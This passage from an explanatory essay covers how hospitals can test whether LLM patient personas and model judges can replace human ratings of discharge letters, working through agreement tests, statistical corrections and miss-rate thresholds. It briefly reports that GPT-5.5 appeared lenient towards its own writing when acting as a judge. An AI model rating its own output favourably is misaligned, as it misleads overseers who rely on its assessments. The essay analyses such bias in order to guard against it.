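Reading transcripts one at a time is no substitute for such an audit. The physicians in Cook and colleagues' study found no bias in any of its 60 conversations. But a single transcript in which a gay man reports anal sex is unremarkable, and the stereotype can be detected only by counting such reports across hundreds of transcripts.

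*DischargeBench* avoids part of this problem by taking the medical facts from real records. Its prompt still states the patient's race, which could affect what the model improvises, and it does not compare results by race. The benchmark also excludes everyone over 65 and anyone with a recorded psychiatric or cognitive disorder, so it leaves out many of the people who find discharge instructions hardest to follow.

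### Realistic to a physician, or like a patient

Schlager and colleagues also had nine clinicians rate 540 conversations without telling them which were real. The clinicians judged 75% of the new simulator's conversations realistic, at most 30% of those from earlier simulators, and 47% of the real visits. Perhaps the real visits scored lower than the new simulator's conversations because transcripts of ordinary speech look odd on paper. Since real conversations could score lower than simulated ones, the ratings measured how believable a conversation seemed rather than how accurately it reproduced a real visit.

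The comparison of disclosure pace is better evidence, because it measures simulated behaviour against what real patients did. Such comparisons are uncommon. *The Average Patient* (2026) notes that several benchmarks of simulated psychiatric patients test whether a transcript looks plausible to a rater, but don't compare the answers with those of real respondents. It also cites a study in which simulated patients with eating disorders scored near the maximum on a symptom questionnaire, so the severe cases no longer stood out from the milder ones. A clinician judging plausibility might have missed this problem, because each patient could have been convincing individually.

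*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with actors trained to play patients, because privacy makes real conversations hard to obtain. The actors are a practical reference, but they also portray someone's idea of a patient.

People can perform differently with a simulated patient than with an actor, even when they find both equally good to talk to. In *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient* (Yanagita, 2026), 48 medical students interviewed both a text-based GPT-4o patient and a physician acting the same cases. The students reported similar satisfaction and rapport with both, but specialists scored their interviews with the GPT-4o patient lower (22.7 against 23.9 points). Typing instead of talking may explain the difference. An educator model could likewise do better or worse with simulated patients than with real ones, and we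 can't tell which from the physicians' ratings in *DischargeBench*. Nobody has yet compared *DischargeBench*'s comprehension scores with what real patients understand after the same explanation.

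## How to test whether persona ratings can replace human ratings

Substitution means using persona ratings in place of some or all human ratings for a stated purpose. How closely the two must match depends on what a hospital wants to do with the scores, and different purposes need different evidence.

| Purpose | What to measure | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a draft | Share of warnings that a clinician or patient confirms | People treat a lack of warnings as approval |
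| Ranking systems | Whether personas and people prefer the same system | The persona favours one system's style |
| Estimating an average score | The persona's bias, and its correlation with human ratings text by text | A bias shifts the whole estimate |
| Clearing a single text for use with a patient | Share of seriously flawed texts that the persona passes | Rare dangerous texts barely affect the average |

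Using a persona to find faults requires the least evidence, because a person checks each warning before acting on it. The persona's ratings of the letters don't have to match human ratings. If a clinician confirms 40 of a persona's 100 warnings, the hospital can decide whether those 40 were worth the time spent checking the other 60.

A uniform bias doesn't affect a hospital's comparison of two drafting systems, but a preference for one system's style does. A judge that is lenient towards its own writing, as GPT-5.5 appeared to be, could pick the wrong system even if its scores correlate well with clinicians' scores.

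Approving individual texts is the most demanding use of persona ratings, and a good average is poor evidence for that use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, scored 30 models on real cases of cancer of the upper throat. The models' average scores for following safety requirements ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100. Yet the median model broke at least one requirement in 37.6% of the cases about treatment and 87.7% of those about how far the cancer had spread. Failures add up because the cases had four to five safety requirements on average. A model that meets each of five requirements 95% of the time, independently, still breaks at least one in 23% of cases.

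### Can a persona take one rater's place?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test of whether a model's ratings can replace human ratings in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 texts. The investigator leaves out one rater at a time, then compares how well that person and the model match the remaining raters.

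Suppose clinicians A and B call a note safe, C calls it unsafe, and the persona calls it safe. When the investigator leaves out A, the persona and A both agree with B but not with C, so they tie. When the investigator leaves out C, the persona agrees with both remaining clinicians and C agrees with neither, so the persona wins.

For each clinician, the investigator calculates *f*, the share of notes on which the persona did at least as well as the clinician, and *h*, the share on which the clinician did at least as well as the persona. The persona beats that clinician if *f* is significantly greater than *h* − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The persona passes if it beats at least half of the clinicians after a statistical correction for multiple comparisons.

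Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for untrained online workers, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. This makes the test easiest to pass when the raters are clinicians and errors can cause harm. However, they accept that the consequences of mistakes can affect the choice of ε, and that a high-stakes use can require the model to beat more than half of the raters.

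With an ε of 0.2, a useless judge can pass. For example, three clinicians might agree that 10 of 100 notes are unsafe and the other 90 safe, while a judge calls all 100 safe and so misses every unsafe note. The judge ties with each clinician on 90 notes and loses on 10, so *f* is 0.90 and *h* is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than 0.2 (p < 0.001), so the judge beats all three clinicians.

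In one of the ten data sets that Calderon and colleagues used, human raters had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. The small model Mistral 7B passed the test on that criterion because its scores were similarly lopsided, although across the whole data set they barely correlated with the human scores (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight when ratings are this uneven. That adjustment seems essential to me for safety ratings.

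Their results also support testing each criterion separately. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed the test on colour features but struggled with shape features. Similarly, a patient persona's ratings could pass the test for clarity but fail it for whether a letter explains what to do next.

This test requires the same people to rate every text, which is hard to arrange with busy clinicians. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the replacement is unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, the judge that calls everything safe would fail. Replacing one of the three unanimous clinicians with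 that judge lowers alpha from 1 to 0.47.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets, none about discharge letters. With the standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set passed. Whether a model passed depended more on the data set than on the model or prompt. One image data set also included correct labels. On that data set, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the human raters, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

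### What a panel cannot establish

Matching human raters means little if they hardly agree with one another. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random could pass their test when human agreement was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The nutrition experts' safety scores and the maternal health experts' communication scores would probably both fall below that threshold. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could also choose weak raters to make a model look good. A report on either test should therefore state who the raters were and how well they agreed.

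High agreement among human raters doesn't guarantee that their ratings are correct, because they may all miss the same error. If all three clinicians overlook that a note leaves out the switch from fondaparinux, they will all rate it complete. A persona that catches the omission will then disagree with every clinician and score worse than one that misses it, which will get full marks. To prevent this, researchers can have the panel read the note beside the record, or ask patients what they would do with their injections based on the note.

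The panel must also be made up of the people the persona represents. Clinicians can't validate a patient persona, and neither can a panel of patients who all have degrees. Omar and colleagues show the problem using chatbot safety ratings from people in 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but three of the four failed among Latinx raters when they tested each group separately.

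Both tests also replace only one rater at a time. If a persona is acceptable as one of three readers, the other two are still people who may notice what it misses. Neither test covers a hospital replacing all three with copies of the persona, which would leave no person to notice.

### Combining persona ratings with human ones

A hospital can combine human and persona ratings to estimate an average score. Suppose it has 1,000 discharge letters and can afford to have patients rate 100 of them for clarity. It picks those 100 at random and has a persona rate all 1,000. The patients' average is 3.9 out of 5. The persona's average is 4.4 on the same 100 letters and 4.2 on the other 900.

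The persona is too generous, but its ratings still contain useful information. They suggest that the 100 letters were slightly clearer than the rest, so 3.9 is probably too high for the whole set. The hospital can correct for this with

corrected average = human average + λ × (persona average on the other texts − persona average on the shared texts).

The weight λ determines how much the persona's ratings count. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 3.9 + (4.2 − 4.4) = 3.7. With λ = 0.45, it is 3.81. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

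Because the hospital chose the 100 letters at random, the difference in brackets is zero on average. The generosity of the persona's ratings therefore cancels out, regardless of its size or the weight. The weight does affect the variance of the corrected average, which measures how much that average would differ from one random sample to the next.

Let *n* be the number of texts that people and the persona both rated, and *N* the number that only the persona rated. Let *s*² be the variance of the human ratings, *q*² the variance of the persona's ratings, and *r* the correlation between the two, text by text. The variance of the corrected average is then

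*s*²/*n* − 2λ*rsq*/*n* + λ²*q*² × (1/*n* + 1/*N*).

The first term is the variance of the human average alone. The second is what the persona saves by moving up and down with the human ratings, and the third is the noise that its own ratings add. The total is smallest when

λ = (*rs*/*q*) × *N*/(*n* + *N*),

and putting this weight back into the formula gives

variance = (*s*²/*n*) × (1 − *r*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*)).

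Dividing *n* by the factor on the right gives the number of human ratings needed for the same precision without a persona. The table shows this number for 100 shared texts. The last column assumes that the persona's ratings vary as much as the human ones.

| Correlation | Best weight, 900 more persona ratings | Best weight, unlimited persona ratings | Weight of 1, 900 more persona ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
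| 0.2 | 104 | 104 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 236 | 278 | 196 |

Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2 between digital twins and the people they represented. At that correlation, 900 persona ratings provide about as much information as four human ratings, and adding more personas barely helps. Giving the persona ratings full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring them, because they then add more noise than information.

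The correlations from earlier sections can be roughly converted to the same scale. The MAJ-EVAL panel's correlation of 0.39 for the overall quality of medical summaries would make 100 human ratings as informative as about 116. The median correlation of 0.69 that Li and colleagues found between judges and experts would make them as informative as about 175. That would considerably reduce the number of human ratings needed, but most of those judges weren't standing in for patients.

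Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses an equivalent formula to plan studies. Suppose an investigator wants the precision of 200 human ratings, and a pilot study finds an *r*² of 0.7. If a model rates 2,000 texts, people need to rate only 65 of them. Having the model rate more texts cannot reduce that number below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7). If the pilot overestimates the correlation, the study will be too small.

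People should also rate more texts of the kind whose ratings the model predicts badly. In Kim's example, *r*² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 texts and 0.3 for the other half. The cheapest design has people rate 33 texts from the first half and 61 from the second. A hospital using this design would show patients more of the letters that go to readers the persona imitates poorly.

The method fails if the letters that people rate aren't a random sample. If nurses hand the questionnaire only to patients who seem alert, the correction will be accurate for those patients but not for the whole ward. Human ratings used to improve the prompt also shouldn't be used to check it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that people who build model judges rarely use separate data for the two steps.

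Arawjo recommends dropping a judge whose *r*² is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45) and considers a judge worthwhile if its *r*² is at least about 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63). By that rule, the twins in the study by Peng and colleagues would be dropped.

For yes-or-no verdicts, false positives limit how much a judge's labels can add to human ones. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, started with 200 human-labelled samples and added up to 5,000 model-labelled ones. The judges recognised most good results but also passed many bad ones, so even thousands of their labels could not replace a modest number of human labels. Lenient judges of medical answers also pass many bad answers.

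### What happens without the correction

Averaging many persona ratings removes random error but not bias. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' average answer was off by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations. An average from *m* randomly chosen people has a typical error of 1/√*m* standard deviations, which equals 0.352 when *m* is 1/0.352², or about eight. With that much bias, the average from a very large number of personas would be about as accurate as the average from eight people.

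Ratings from the eight people would at least have a margin of error that reflects the real uncertainty. Suppose patients' true average rating for clarity is 3.50, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10,000 personas with the same spread average 3.85. The usual calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 3.83 to 3.87, which looks precise but excludes the true average.

Comparisons between systems have the same problem. Arawjo found that ordinary significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. With many common measures of agreement for numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge has little random error, so even a slight preference for one system becomes statistically significant. The correction is therefore still needed when agreement is high.

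### Can digital twins make up for missing people?

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twins can make up for missing participants when a study recruits fewer people than planned. It calls twins "statistically substitutable" if a smaller human sample plus twins gives a valid estimate at least as precise as the full human sample would have given.

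The variance formula gives the minimum correlation for this. With *n* people and unlimited twins, the variance is (*s*²/*n*)(1 − *r*²). With the planned number of people, *N*₀, it would have been *s*²/*N*₀. The twins can close the gap only if

*r*² > 1 − *n*/*N*₀.

A study that is 10% short needs a correlation above 0.32, and one that recruits only half of its participants needs more than 0.71.

Wang and colleagues tested this in 12 experiments, with participants from the same pool as Peng and colleagues and twins based on GPT-4.1-mini. Each experiment compared two conditions, so they measured how well the twins predicted who would answer above or below the average for their condition. The median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. At the actual study sizes, the twins could not make up for a 10% shortfall in participants in any of the 12 experiments, across 500 random draws.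 Even in the experiment where they did best, the twins could have replaced at most 6.7% of the participants.

Some of these twins would have passed a check that compared only average effects. In an experiment on whether people choose differently when a text describes the options as losses instead of gains, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for humans and 0.94 for the twins, but the twins' correlation with individual people was 0.003. In the experiment where that correlation was highest, the twins' effect went in the wrong direction. A hospital therefore has to measure the correlation as well, because a realistic average doesn't show that personas will save it any human ratings.

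The researchers then tested personas on attitudes toward political parties, a topic that should suit them better because a persona's own party is directly relevant. In an earlier study, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Six models, some newer and some older, played these people. The best, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222, and no model could have reduced the variance by more than about 7%.

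Finally, they applied the correction they had estimated from these people to personas of 1,387 other Americans. This assumes that the personas err in the same way in both groups, which nobody could check because the second group had never answered the questions.

Precision also got worse. When the researchers estimated the best weight from 115 people at a time, the variance rose for all six models, by 1% for GPT-4.1-mini and by 308% for Llama 4 Scout. This happened because the formula for the corrected average multiplies the weight by the difference in brackets. That difference is close to zero within one population, so an error in the weight hardly matters, but it can be large between two populations. If the persona averages differ by 0.8 points and the weight is off by 0.3, the estimate moves by 0.24 points.

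A hospital can't safely use another hospital's correction for persona ratings. If a persona overrates letters by half a point for a university clinic's patients and by a full point for a rural hospital's patients, the clinic's correction leaves the rural hospital's estimate half a point too high. The rural hospital could discover this only by asking its own patients to rate the letters.

These twins answered questions about attitudes and choices, and none of them rated a text. Ratings of letters may be easier to predict, but a hospital would have to measure the correlation on letters to find out.

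### A validation procedure for a hospital

Suppose a hospital sends 20,000 discharge letters a year and wants to use a persona evaluator to decide which drafts can go out without a physician reading them. This is the most demanding purpose, so physicians should keep reading every draft until the test is over.

Before it sees any results, the hospital should define a serious error and set the miss rate it will accept. The rate is easier to judge when converted into a number of letters. If 1% of 20,000 drafts a year contain a serious error, such as telling a patient to take two blood thinners, that makes 200 drafts. A persona that misses 5% of them lets 10 dangerous letters through. Whether 10 is acceptable depends partly on how many the physicians miss now, which the hospital should measure on the same drafts.

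To show with 95% confidence that the persona's miss rate is below 5%, the hospital needs at least 59 drafts with serious errors, and the persona must catch them all. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would have only about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of doing so. If the hospital allows one miss, it needs 93 such drafts. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 drafts with no misses.

Finding serious errors by random sampling would be slow. At an error rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 5,900 drafts to find 59 of them. The hospital can instead collect errors from incident reports, patients' complaints and physicians' corrections to drafts. It can also insert errors into sound letters, as Gupta and colleagues did with notes. Inserted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the hospital should report the two miss rates separately.

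A collection like this contains only the kinds of error that somebody has already noticed, so clinicians should also check a random sample of the drafts that the persona passed against the full record. This can reveal new kinds of error, but a sample with no errors is weak evidence of safety. If 300 passed drafts contain no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which is no better than before the screening.

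The persona's scores can help decide which other drafts people read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by automatic scores, and adding more complicated corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify using them. The hospital might have people read half of the low-scoring drafts and a tenth of the rest. When it calculates an average, it must then give each draft read from the second group five times the weight of one from the first.

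Clinicians can judge whether a letter matches the record, but patients have to show whether they understand it. For each letter, the hospital should ask several patients what they would do about their medicines and whom they would call, and have a clinician mark the answers. The hospital should also run the model on the same letters, with and without the persona.

The persona's miss rate should be measured separately for each patient group. Suppose a tenth of the seriously unclear letters go to patients with little schooling, and the persona misses 30% of those but only 2% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 4.8%, just within the 5% limit, even though it fails badly for the patients who most need a clear letter. Showing that the persona meets the limit in every group takes at least 59 flawed letters per group. Where the hospital can't find that many, such as for patients who speak a less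 common language, a person should keep reading that group's letters.

A pass applies only to the exact model, prompt and rubric that the hospital tested. Even a routine update could change the miss rate, given how differently two Claude models played the same patients. The hospital should keep a set of rated letters that nobody uses to adjust the prompt, and run the persona on it again after every change. A new model for drafting letters may make different mistakes from those in the old set, so clinicians and patients have to rate a fresh sample of its letters before any go out without human review.
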